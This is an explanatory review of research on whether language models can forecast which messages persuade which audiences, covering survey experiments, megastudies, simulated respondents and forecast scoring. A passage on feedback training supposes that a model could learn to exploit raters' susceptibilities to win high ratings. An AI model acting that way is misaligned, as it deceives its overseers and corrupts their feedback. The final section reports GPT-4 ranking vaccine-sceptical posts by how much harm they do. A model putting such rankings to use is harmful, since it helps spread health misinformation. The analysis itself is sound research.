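# How well language models forecast which messages will persuade which audiences

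## Messages, audiences and how persuasion is measured

A persuasion forecast predicts how much a message will change the attitudes or behaviour of the people who receive it. Campaigns, health agencies and advertisers want such forecasts because they usually have more drafts than they can test. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, are a new way to make these forecasts. Researchers have begun to compare the models' forecasts with how people responded to the messages.

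Suppose a city council wants to charge drivers for entering the centre. Its staff have written ten short messages in favour of the charge, each promising a different benefit, such as cleaner air, emptier roads or money for schools. The council wants to know which message will change opinion most among the city's adults. It could run a trial and wait for the result, or ask a language model for a forecast this afternoon. To judge the forecast, someone would still have to measure how much each message changes opinion.

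### What an experiment measures

The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average attitude or behaviour between people randomly chosen to see it and people not shown it. To measure ten such effects, the council recruits 18,700 adults and randomly assigns them to eleven groups of 1,700. Ten groups read one message each. The eleventh, the control group, reads nothing about the charge. Then everyone answers the same question. If 680 people in the control group (40%) support the charge and 765 of those who read about cleaner air (45%) do, that message has an effect of 5 percentage points. If 731 of those who read about emptier roads (43%) support the charge, that message has an effect of 3 points.

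Random assignment matters because people who choose to see a message differ from people who don't. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, give the example of a negotiation. People may concede when they already expect agreement, so in recorded conversations deals will tend to follow concessions even where the concession had no effect. In their notation, such records can be used to estimate $P(Y \mid h, a)$, the chance of response $Y$ given the history $h$ and a move $a$ that somebody happened to make. Choosing a move requires $P(Y \mid h, \operatorname{do}(a))$, the chance of that response if the move is imposed.

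Jiang and Wang set three conditions for a direct test of a forecast: the experimenter or the system assigns the action, a real person responds, and someone scores a prediction of that response that used only information available beforehand. They audited 113 works, most of them about models of a partner or opponent in some interaction. Nine measured a person's response to an assigned action in their main evaluation, and two of those also scored a forecast that met the third condition. None of the 25 language-model works in the sample met all three conditions. Jiang and Wang caution that this describes their sample, not the whole field. Trials of rival messages meet the conditions more easily because the experimenter already assigns the messages.

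Even a well-run trial leaves some uncertainty. With 1,700 people per group, each effect in the council's trial has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 1.7 points, as does the 2-point gap between the clean-air and emptier-roads messages. After testing nearly 19,000 participants, the council would be fairly sure that the clean-air message works but unsure whether it beats the emptier-roads message.

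Researchers must also choose which outcome to measure. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, sort the outcomes in persuasion research into attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The studies they pooled recorded these in forms ranging from five-point scales to yes-or-no counts. The choice can matter a great deal, because a message that changes survey answers may not change behaviour. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Among the human participants, belief about climate change and climate-friendly action correlated at only 0.11, and the interventions' effects on belief were practically uncorrelated with their effects on action (−0.03).

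A cheaper method skips the control group and asks readers how persuasive they find each message, a measure called perceived message effectiveness. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own stance. Hölbling and colleagues add that such ratings may overstate persuasion because people give the answer that sounds right or respond to a hypothetical. Defenders of the method cite evidence such as the correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude found in the meta-analysis *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*.

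That figure is less reassuring if the correlation is calculated across people. Residents who already like the charge will tend to call every leaflet convincing and support the charge afterwards, while those who hate it will tend to do the reverse. Ratings and attitudes would then correlate even if no leaflet had changed anyone's mind. To learn whether the leaflets with higher average ratings also have larger effects, the council needs a correlation across messages instead.

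### Best on average, and best for whom

So far the council has looked for one message to send to everybody, but it might also consider whether to send drivers and non-drivers different ones. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points, for a city where half the adults drive.

| Message | No audience difference: drivers | No audience difference: non-drivers | Audience difference: drivers | Audience difference: non-drivers | Average, either case |
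|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | +5 | +5 | +2 | +8 | +5 |
| Emptier roads | +3 | +3 | +4 | +2 | +3 |

An audience difference is a real difference between groups or persons in how much the same message moves them. Statisticians call this an interaction or a heterogeneous effect. The averages in the table would be the same without it, so a forecaster can rank the messages correctly for people in general without knowing about it. A forecaster who also knows that drivers respond better to the emptier-roads message can send each group its best message, which yields an average of 6 points, against 5 for sending everyone the clean-air message. That extra point is what microtargeting (choosing or writing a message for a person using data about that person) would add here. Picking the better of the two messages for everyone added 2 points.

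Some audience differences help identify who is persuadable but not which message to send to whom. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants with a stronger taste for effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale, whereas expertise in the subject gave no extra protection. A group that is harder to persuade overall may still be most persuaded by the same message as everyone else. Tailoring helps only when the ranking of messages differs between groups.

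Audience differences are also hard to measure precisely. If the council's groups are each half drivers and half non-drivers, the standard error of the difference between the two audiences' effects is about 3.4 points, twice that of the overall effect. The clean-air message's 6-point gap, though huge by the standards of the example, would then be less than two standard errors from zero. Measuring the difference as precisely as the overall effect would take four times as many people.

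Tests of a forecast also have to separate knowing which messages work better in general from knowing what will persuade a particular person. For a negotiating assistant, Jiang and Wang propose comparing a baseline that predicts only each move's average acceptance rate with a model that also sees the conversation. If the model can't beat the baseline, its apparent insight into the person may only be knowledge that one move generally works better than the other.

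### Getting a forecast out of a model

The simplest way for the council to get a forecast is to describe its audience to the model, paste in the ten messages, and ask for a ranking or an estimate of each message's effect in percentage points.

The alternative is to have the model stand in for the audience. A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a person with a given profile would. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) built one for each of 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, asked them candidate questions for 2026, and registered the predictions before the new survey went out. For satisfaction with local businesses, the predicted average was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, with city residents 0.65 standard deviations below county residents. This is not an audience difference as defined above, because no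 one was shown a message and the gap therefore doesn't measure how far a message shifts each group's answers.

To forecast an effect, the researcher runs the simulated survey with the message and again without it, then subtracts. A real person can't both have read a leaflet and not have read it, which is why experiments compare groups. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that uses a GPT model to simulate survey answers, makes a virtue of the fact that this limit disappears in simulation. The same simulated person $i$, with characteristics $x_i$, answers under both conditions:

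$$\tau_i = g(t=1;\, x_i) - g(t=0;\, x_i)$$

Here $g$ is the model's answer, $t$ indicates whether the prompt contains the treatment, and the forecast effect is the average of $\tau_i$ over all the simulated people. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, forecast effects in this general way, comparing GPT-4's simulated answers across the conditions of 70 American survey experiments.

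A simulation can predict support accurately and still misjudge a message's effect, because the effect is the difference between two predictions. If real support is 40% without the message and 45% with it, and the simulation gives 41% and 43%, each simulated figure is within 2 points of the truth, but the forecast effect is 2 points instead of 5. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour, and Li and Ji's results show that lifelike answers are a poor guide. Their three models missed individual answers by 24.3 to 26.1 points on 100-point scales, hardly worse than two regression methods fitted to human data (23.0 and 23.7), but their error on the effects of the interventions was about twice that of the regressions. The prompt style that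 gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the size of the errors may not carry over to stronger systems, but the warning against choosing a prompt by its realism doesn't depend on how large the errors are.

### Scoring a forecast

Most studies report the correlation between forecast and measured effects, which is 1 when the two rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 human experts on a single large experiment and found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts.

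Sampling error lowers a correlation even when the forecast is good, and the noise-adjusted correlation is meant to correct for this. Suppose the ten measured effects have a variance of 4. With 1,700 people per group, each message's figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so sampling error accounts for 1.44 of the 4. The control group's error doesn't add to this because all ten effects share it. Real differences between messages make up the other 2.56, or 64%. A perfect forecast would correlate with the measured effects at about √0.64 = 0.8, so an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The correction is reasonable, but it grows quickly as trials get noisier, so a high adjusted correlation may be due in large part to a small trial. If sampling error had accounted for 3.24 of the 4, the same 0.4 would have become 0.92.

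The share of message pairs ordered correctly is easier to picture. Ten messages make 45 pairs, and random guessing would order about half of them correctly. However, misordering two messages with effects of 5.0 and 4.9 counts as the same error as misordering two with effects of 5 and 0.

The correlation and the share of pairs don't measure whether the forecasts are the right size, so the average error in percentage points is also needed. Forecasts of 10 and 6 for effects of 5 and 3 put the messages in the right order but are off by 4 points on average, the same error as forecasting no effect at all. This is true whenever forecasts are double the real effects. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the *Nature* study, reports that GPT-4 put effects at around twice their real size. Such forecasts can still help a council choose between leaflets, but not decide whether leaflets are worth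 the money.

The most important choice is which effects to include in the same correlation. An across-study correlation pools effects from many experiments, while a within-study correlation compares messages tested for the same goal in one experiment. Here are three invented experiments with four messages each.

| Topic | Measured effects of messages 1–4 | Forecast effects of messages 1–4 | Within-study correlation |
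|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion law | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Road charge | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9, 6, 8 | 0 |
| Obscure licensing rule | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 12, 14, 11, 13 | 0 |

The correlation between forecast and measured effects is 0.93 across all twelve effects but zero within each experiment, and the forecasts order three of the six pairs correctly, as expected by chance. All the accuracy comes from knowing that people change their minds more readily about an obscure rule than about abortion. This could help someone decide which topics to campaign on, but not which of ten messages to use for one road charge.

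Real data show the same pattern less strongly. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for effects pooled over the 70 experiments. It is the working-paper version of the *Nature* study, which found lower correlations in 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments against the same outcome.

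### Training, and the people who rate the answers

Language models are trained in stages. In the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, describe this text as coming from the internet and books for the GPT-3 family. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests with suitable replies, so that the model answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.

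Feedback training comes next. The developer collects judgements from raters, who compare or score the model's answers. Developers often use those judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers as the raters would, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Under this arrangement, a highly rated answer may not be a good one, because a rater who is convinced by a wrong answer will rate it highly. Text from the internet and books contains many arguments and people's reactions to them, so a base model might be able to forecast what sways readers before any rater has seen its work. Feedback training could then reward the model for using that ability on the raters. This would be exploitation, meaning that the model gets high ratings through raters' errors or susceptibilities instead of through better answers. The model would have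 to forecast well enough to tell which of several answers to the same question raters would find more convincing, and then act on that forecast.

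## Forecasting the results of survey experiments

Survey experiments are a good way to find out whether a model can forecast reactions to a text, because researchers have already run thousands of them and recorded how people answered. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer published the best-known test of this kind, first as a working paper in 2024 and then in *Nature* in July 2026.

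The published version covers 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. All 70 used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. This makes them a fairer test of forecasting than a set of journal articles. Journals prefer striking results, which often combine a modest effect with a lucky sample, so a forecaster who got the true effect right could look wrong. Hewitt and colleagues counted 476 effects and 105,165 participants in the working paper, so its figures may differ slightly from the final ones.

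### From a prompt to a predicted effect

If the council's clean-air leaflet were one of the experiments, GPT-4's prompt would contain a fictional participant's profile, the leaflet's text, the question about support for the charge, and the answer scale. The profile gives age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz. GPT-4 then estimates how this person would answer. Another set of prompts leaves the leaflet out.

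One such answer is not very informative, so the team averaged the answers to many prompts in each condition and then took the difference. If the answers average 54% support with the leaflet and 45% without it, the forecast effect is 9 points.

Averaging forecasts across prompts removes errors that change from one prompt to the next, such as an odd reaction to one phrase, but not errors that all the prompts share. The gain can still be large. Lippert and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same request fifty times. Single runs correlated with the measured effects at 0.75 on average and 0.45 at worst, while the average of all fifty correlated at 0.89. The researchers in their study gained even more from pooling, going from 0.61 for the average individual to 0.87 for the group. GPT-4 therefore beat the researchers on single forecasts but roughly tied with them on averages.

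### Accuracy beside human forecasters

In the working paper, GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the pooled forecasts of laypeople and 0.88 for the average of the two. The published version describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, a more modest claim than the working paper's "equaling or surpassing". Bickley reports that the combination was also more accurate than either source alone in the published version.

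A little algebra shows why mixing the two helps, and why it doesn't help more. If two sets of forecasts have the same spread, correlate with the outcomes at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and correlate with each other at $\rho$, then their average correlates with the outcomes at

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

Putting in 0.85, 0.79 and 0.88 gives a $\rho$ of about 0.74, so GPT-4's forecasts and the laypeople's largely agreed. If $\rho$ had been 0.6, the average forecast would have reached a correlation of 0.92. These results suggest that, for a council with no budget, GPT-4 forecasts about as well as a crowd of laypeople and is much easier to consult.

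The 0.85 is an across-study correlation, and the correlations for the megastudies were lower.

### Whether GPT-4 remembered the answers

GPT-4's training text may include papers that report some of these experiments, so the model could have repeated their results instead of forecasting them. To check, the team compared studies whose results were public before GPT-4's training data ended with studies whose results were not. If GPT-4 were relying on memory, its forecasts should have been more accurate for the public studies, but in the working paper the correlation was lower for those studies (0.74) than for the others (0.90). The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the cutoff date.

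This is good evidence against recall as the source of the accuracy, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 forecasts new studies better than old ones, because a correlation also depends on how widely the true effects vary. Suppose the forecast errors have a standard deviation $s$ of 5 points in both groups. If the true effects have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, which is 0.89 when $\sigma$ is 10 points and 0.74 when $\sigma$ is 5.5 points. A difference in how widely the true effects vary could therefore produce most of the gap, even if GPT-4 forecast both groups equally well.

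The test also can't show that GPT-4 had read nothing relevant, and the model had probably read about many similar experiments. But a campaign adviser who has studied a hundred old trials relies on the same kind of knowledge, and the council would pay for it, provided its leaflet resembles those in the trials.

Lippert and colleagues faced less risk of leakage because their target experiment was still unpublished when they ran the test, but they checked for it anyway. They gave GPT-4 five of the six traits that participants in the experiment had rated and asked it to add another, and it never supplied the missing one. When they asked for recent publications on the subject, it never listed the study. Researchers who know an experiment's results can also leak them through the prompt, by rewording it until the forecasts look right, perhaps without meaning to. Lippert and colleagues, who already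 knew the results, settled on one prompt and kept it.

### Forecasts that are too large but in the right order

GPT-4's raw forecasts in the working paper were off by 10.9 percentage points. Multiplying every forecast by 0.56 reduced the error to 5.3 points. Like GPT-4, human forecasters overestimated the effects, according to taz.

Multiplying the predictions by 0.56 did not change the correlation. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations, and multiplying one set by a positive constant scales the covariance and that product equally. Inflated predictions therefore do not harm the ranking of messages as long as the model inflates every message's effect by about the same factor.

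A model may not inflate every effect by the same factor. Suppose it overestimates the effect of an emotional leaflet by a factor of 2.5 and that of a factual one by 1.5. If the true effects are 4 and 5 points, the forecasts are 10 and 7.5, and the council prints the less persuasive leaflet. The high correlation across the archive suggests that GPT-4 inflated effects fairly evenly across very different experiments. It is weaker evidence about ten leaflets whose true effects lie within a few points of each other, where slightly uneven inflation is enough to change their order.

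The corrected sizes also need some caution. The factor of 0.56 comes from comparing forecasts with human results, so applying it to a new leaflet assumes that the leaflet is like the experiments in the archive. An error of 5.3 points is as large as the effect of the council's best message. Errors may well be smaller where the effects are small, but a rescaled forecast of 5 points is a weak basis for setting a printing budget.

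### The same test on 156 psychology experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) instead took 156 studies from 50 articles published in five psychology and management journals between 2015 and 2024. Each study asked participants to read a scenario and respond to it. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 one condition at a time. They generated as many simulated answers as the original study had participants, then ran the original analysis on them.

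The main measure is the replication rate, the share of statistically significant human findings for which the simulated data gave a significant result in the same direction. For main effects (the overall effect of one treatment), the rates were 72.7% for GPT-4, 76.2% for DeepSeek and 80.6% for Claude. For interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, they ranged from 46% to 63%.

These rates make the models look more accurate than they are, because the models produced significant results for most main effects, even those that were not significant in the human study. For those effects, GPT-4 still produced a significant result 67.8% of the time, DeepSeek 82.8% and Claude 79.5%. Screening ideas with GPT-4 in this way would therefore keep most of the ideas that don't work. Across all main effects, 73.4% were significant in the human study and 80.6% in GPT-4's simulations. A rough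 calculation from these figures shows that a significant result from GPT-4 raises the chance that the human result was significant from 73% to about 78%, while a non-significant one lowers it to about 56%.

Cui and colleagues suggest that some of the human null results may come from studies with too few participants to detect a real effect, and that models give cleaner data because they don't get tired or distracted. That may explain some of the null results, but cleaner data can't fully explain why the simulated effects were also far too big. The team converted every effect to a correlation and then to Fisher's Z, a standard rescaling of correlations. On this scale, the human effects averaged 0.27, against 0.52 for GPT-4, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Claude.

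A standardised effect is the gap between two conditions divided by the spread of answers within them, so it can be too large because the gap is too large or because the spread is too small. Both were true of GPT-4, whose gaps were about two and a half times the human ones and whose spread within conditions was 45% smaller. The narrow spread matters to psychologists, who work in standardised units, but the council counts percentage points, so only the oversized gaps would affect it. If the gaps are too large because GPT-4 processes every word while real readers skim, the inflation should be worst for the messages that people are least inclined to read, which is a reason to doubt that shrinking every predicted gap by the same factor would work.

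The models' predictions may be more inflated than these figures suggest. Effects published in journals tend to be overestimates, and the models predicted even larger ones. Preregistered studies are a better benchmark because they are less prone to this problem.

The rank correlation between simulated and human effects was 0.51 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for each of the other two models, which is respectable but well short of 0.85. Noise in the human data probably explains part of the shortfall. Cui and colleagues point out that repeating experiments on new human participants gives similar correlations. The three models' similar results fit this explanation, although models that share the same mistakes would also get similar results. All three did much better on psychology (around 0.6) than on management studies (around 0.35).

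The checks for memorised results are weaker here than in the 70-experiment archive. GPT-4 replicated 75.0% of the main effects from studies before 2022 and 68.2% of those from later ones. The difference isn't significant, but it is in the direction that memorisation would produce. The comparison is a very weak test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, because both were released in 2024 and could have been trained on text from 2022 and 2023. Cui and colleagues also compared open-access articles with paywalled ones, and highly cited articles with rarely cited ones, and found no significant differences for any of the models.

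GPT-4 did much worse on sensitive subjects. It replicated 41.5% of effects involving race, compared with 76.8% of other effects, and 57.8% of effects involving gender, compared with 74.3% of others. Cui and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to give socially desirable answers. Claude showed no significant drop on either subject, so the problem seems specific to particular models. It matters for persuasion because campaigns are often about these subjects, and a model that gives socially desirable answers will misjudge messages that appeal to less admirable motives. GPT-4 also inflated effects involving race less than usual, so a council that shrank all its forecasts by the same factor would shrink those too much.

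Other replication studies have found similar results. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested simulated participants on 133 published findings about the effects of media. They reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested eleven models on nine experiments in operations management. Larger and newer models generally did better, though nearly all of them failed on at least one experiment.

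### What can lie behind a correlation of 0.89

Lippert and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly for the effect sizes in an experiment, without simulating participants. The experiment's 7,665 participants, from 23 countries, saw a man or a woman respond to an incident at work with or without anger, then rated that person on six traits, such as warmth, competence and being out of control. There were 24 effects of anger to predict, one for each combination of trait, gender of the person shown and gender of the participant.

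GPT-4's 0.89 and the experts' 0.87 mostly reflect differences between the six traits, as Lippert and colleagues note. Gender mattered less than expected, so nearly all the variation to forecast was between traits. A forecaster could score very well by knowing that anger makes people seem less warm and less in control. This is the same problem that pooled correlations have, but within a single experiment. The experts did not predict the study's surprising result, the weak gender effects. They expected a backlash against angry women that did not reliably appear.

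Students at the University of Auckland, most of whom had no expertise in the subject, also forecast the results. Individually they did poorly, with an average correlation of 0.38. But the pooled forecasts of two groups, made before the students had any help, correlated with the results at 0.92 and 0.84, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.

Not every language model could do the task, as GPT-3.5 scored only 0.07 with the same prompt. The students who could consult GPT-4 cut their median squared error from 0.27 to 0.23, while those who could only search the web went from 0.30 to 0.28, which was not a significant change. The two improvements didn't differ significantly, so the evidence that a chatbot helps more than a search engine is suggestive at best.

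### Text, Americans and what people say about themselves

Every result so far comes from studies that suit a language model. The archive of 70 experiments contains only American surveys. Cui and colleagues left out experiments that measured behaviour or bodily responses, followed people over time, or had groups interact, because a model can't take part in them. They still had to adapt the prompts for 35.3% of the remaining studies before the models reliably detected the treatment. The adapted studies replicated no better than the others, so the changes don't seem to have produced the successes. But someone forecasting the effect of a new leaflet can't know in advance whether the model will miss its point.

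Survey experiments record what people say, usually right after reading a message. In Li and Ji's climate data, even a perfect forecast of the effects on belief would have been nearly useless for choosing the intervention that got people to act.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tests forecasts of field experiments, in which researchers vary something in people's ordinary lives. It reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments, with weaker results where ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were involved. That is encouraging for forecasts of behaviour, but predicting an experiment's outcome is a coarser test than ranking ten treatments, and a model may be recalling the results of any experiment published before its training ended.

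### Results that move with the analyst's choices

Anyone who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a temperature (how random its answers are), a way of presenting the questions and which facts to put in the profile. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. He simulated 85 people who had answered two psychological scales, using nine models, up to GPT-5 mini, at various settings for temperature or reasoning effort. He also varied the detail in the profiles and whether the model got the questions all together, scale by scale or one by one. A reasonable researcher might have used any of the 252 resulting combinations.

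The combinations varied widely in how well they matched the real answers, and none was best on every measure. Some ranked the participants well but did badly at reproducing the distribution of answers or the correlation between the two scales. Cummins then reran a well-known 2023 study by Argyle and others under 66 alternative configurations. That study had found that GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships among Americans' survey answers. Across the configurations, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

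None of this involved a treatment, so it doesn't show directly that forecasts of persuasive effects swing as widely, but the same risk applies. A campaign that tries several prompts and keeps the one whose ranking it likes has learned nothing from the model. Averaging over many prompts, as Ashokkumar and her colleagues did, makes the wording of any one prompt matter less, although the forecasts still depend on the choice of model and the design of the profiles. Writing down a fixed prompt before seeing any results removes the temptation to choose one for its results, but someone still has to check whether the prompt is good by comparing its forecasts with human results from similar experiments. With a commercial model, that comparison can go out of date because, as Bickley notes, the provider may change or withdraw the model without notice.

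### When a simulation counts as evidence

A score of 0.85 on an archive of past studies gives no statistical guarantee that simulated people can stand in for real ones in the next study, so using them there rests on an assumption. Hullman and colleagues call this a heuristic approach and argue that it can't rule out systematic bias, however good the earlier agreement was.

Their alternative is calibration, which needs some real people. Suppose the council simulates $N$ = 20,000 residents who have read the clean-air leaflet and finds 54% support. It also surveys $n$ = 500 real residents who have read it, of whom 45% support the charge, and simulates those same 500, which gives 53%. The simulation was 8 points too high for the people it can be checked against, so the council subtracts 8 from 54 and gets 46%. In symbols, with $Y_i$ for the real answers and $\hat{f}$ for the simulated ones,

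$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{f}(\tilde{X}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \hat{f}(X_i)\right)$$

where $X_i$ describes a real resident and $\tilde{X}_j$ a simulated one. Doing the same for residents who have read nothing, and subtracting, gives the effect. Provided that the 500 are a random sample of the population that the 20,000 represent, the simulation's bias cancels out. What the council gains is precision, and that depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If simulated and real answers correlate at 0.5 from person to person, the best version of this method makes 500 real respondents worth about 667.

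Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that such gains may be modest because individuals are hard to predict. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins, models set up to answer as particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several estimators of this family improve precision and provide software for splitting a budget between human data and model predictions.

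Calibration would take too long for the council, which wanted an answer this afternoon, and surveying 500 people per leaflet already amounts to a small trial. But Hullman and colleagues don't object to every use of an uncalibrated simulation. They describe an approach in which researchers simulate many designs, use the results to decide which are worth testing, and then test those on people. A model that ranks messages somewhat better than chance is useful for that, and a wrong forecast wastes only a place on the shortlist, as long as the council tests the shortlisted messages. The case for skipping that test is much weaker, and the 0.85 correlation doesn't justify it.

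Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap by training models directly on experiments. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report a 36% improvement in how closely the model's answers matched the distribution of human answers on studies it had not seen. This is progress on realism, but Li and Ji's results are a reason to report the error in treatment effects separately. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) uses the data that Cui and colleagues released, with 63 of the studies for training and others held out for testing. As more developers train on these archives, high scores on them will become less informative, and anyone who tests a later model on the same experiments will have to check again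 whether it memorized the results.

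## Ranking rival messages that pursue the same goal

The council's ten leaflets are all about the same road charge, so the council needs a forecaster with a high within-study correlation, which is much harder to achieve than a high across-study correlation. The designers try to make every leaflet work and discard the hopeless drafts before the trial starts. They have therefore already done the easy part of the forecasting, and the remaining leaflets differ in ways they couldn't judge.

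### How little good messages differ

Campaign advertisements give some idea of how small these differences are. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 American campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns were all Democratic or otherwise left-leaning. They hired Swayable, a company that runs survey experiments, and the researchers used its complete archive, so no campaign could withhold advertisements that had tested poorly.

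Some of the variation in measured effects is due to chance, so the researchers estimated the standard deviation of the true effects. For 2018 they first gave this as 1.5 points, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4. The last column of the table shows the calculated score of a forecaster who knew every true effect exactly, in a trial like the council's with 1,700 people per message. "Downballot" means races below the presidency.

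| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) | Expected correlation for a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

In the presidential race, then, perfect knowledge would earn a correlation that looks like failure.

The differences between advertisements are small, but they matter to a campaign because one advertisement is commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. It is hard to tell in advance which advertisements will be stronger. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues had research assistants code each advertisement for the features that scholars and consultants recommend, such as a negative tone, an ordinary person as messenger, new facts, or an appeal to anger. Features that went with stronger effects in the 2018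 downballot races didn't do so in the 2020 ones, so a consultant who applied the 2018 pattern in 2020 would have been misled. When the researchers put all their main hypotheses into one regression, it explained 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018 and 39% in the 2020 downballot races, on the corrected figures, and none in the presidential race. But they fitted each regression after the results were in, so these percentages don't measure how well the features would have predicted the effects in advance.

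Some of the recommended features are hard even to identify. The assistants agreed closely on the messenger's race and gender, but scored only 0.22 for agreement on how "pushy" an advertisement was, where 1 is perfect agreement. Rules of thumb don't seem to do much better outside politics. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) bases its conclusion on how large and how consistent each choice's advantage was across many studies.

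Small differences between messages' effects also lower a model's correlation, even when its errors stay the same size. If the true effects were only a third as spread out as in the 70 pooled survey experiments, the same errors would reduce GPT-4's correlation from 0.85 to 0.47.

### What GPT-4 managed on the megastudies

Ashokkumar and her colleagues applied the same simulation method to a second archive, which they built from megastudies. In the working paper, this archive held nine studies with 346 effects, about 38 per study. Within studies, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured effects when the outcome was a survey answer and 0.27 when it was behavior in the field.

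If forecasts and effects both follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ puts this share of message pairs in the right order:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

This is only approximate for a real trial, but it gives a fair sense of the scale.

| Forecast | Correlation | Share of pairs in the measured order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 70 pooled survey experiments | 0.85 | 82% |
| GPT-4, survey megastudies | 0.47 | 66% |
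| GPT-4, field megastudies | 0.27 | 59% |
| GPT-4, where experts had also forecast | 0.37 | 62% |
| Experts, same effects | 0.25 | 58% |

For the council's ten leaflets, a correlation of 0.47 means getting about 30 of the 45 pairs in the right order, a modest improvement on the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. The top-ranked leaflet could easily turn out to be the third or fourth best.

GPT-4's 0.37 is about 50% higher than the experts' 0.25, but the difference amounts to only about two more pairs ranked correctly out of 45. In the *Nature* version, which adds six megastudies and 260 effects for a total of 606 effects, the team calls GPT-4's accuracy comparable to that of pooled expert forecasters. As with the main result, the more cautious published claim is the one to rely on.

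Even so, a tie with pooled experts is better than it sounds, because an agency that consults one behavioural scientist would probably get a worse forecast than the pooled one. GPT-4 is also an old model now. It did far better than GPT-3.5 on the experiment that Lippert and colleagues used, so later models may rank messages better than GPT-4 does. But noise in the measured effects limits how much improvement a test on the same megastudies could show.

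### Ranking posts the model would not write

In the working paper, Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested GPT-4 on messages with a bad purpose, a set of vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts. Researchers had already measured how each post affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. GPT-4's forecasts of these effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.49, about the same as in the survey megastudies. The five posts that GPT-4 forecast to be most harmful had lowered readers' vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

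The figure is more trustworthy because GPT-4 picked the five posts without seeing the results. Sampling error was therefore as likely to make them look too mild as too harmful. Picking the five posts with the worst measured effects would have exaggerated the harm, because some of them would have done badly partly by chance.

The 2.77 points combine the harm that vaccine-sceptical posts do in general with the extra harm from GPT-4's selection, so GPT-4's contribution is less clear. If the average post in the set had lowered intentions by 2 points, for example, the selection would have added 0.77 points. The correlation of 0.49 is better evidence that GPT-4 could distinguish more harmful posts from less harmful ones.

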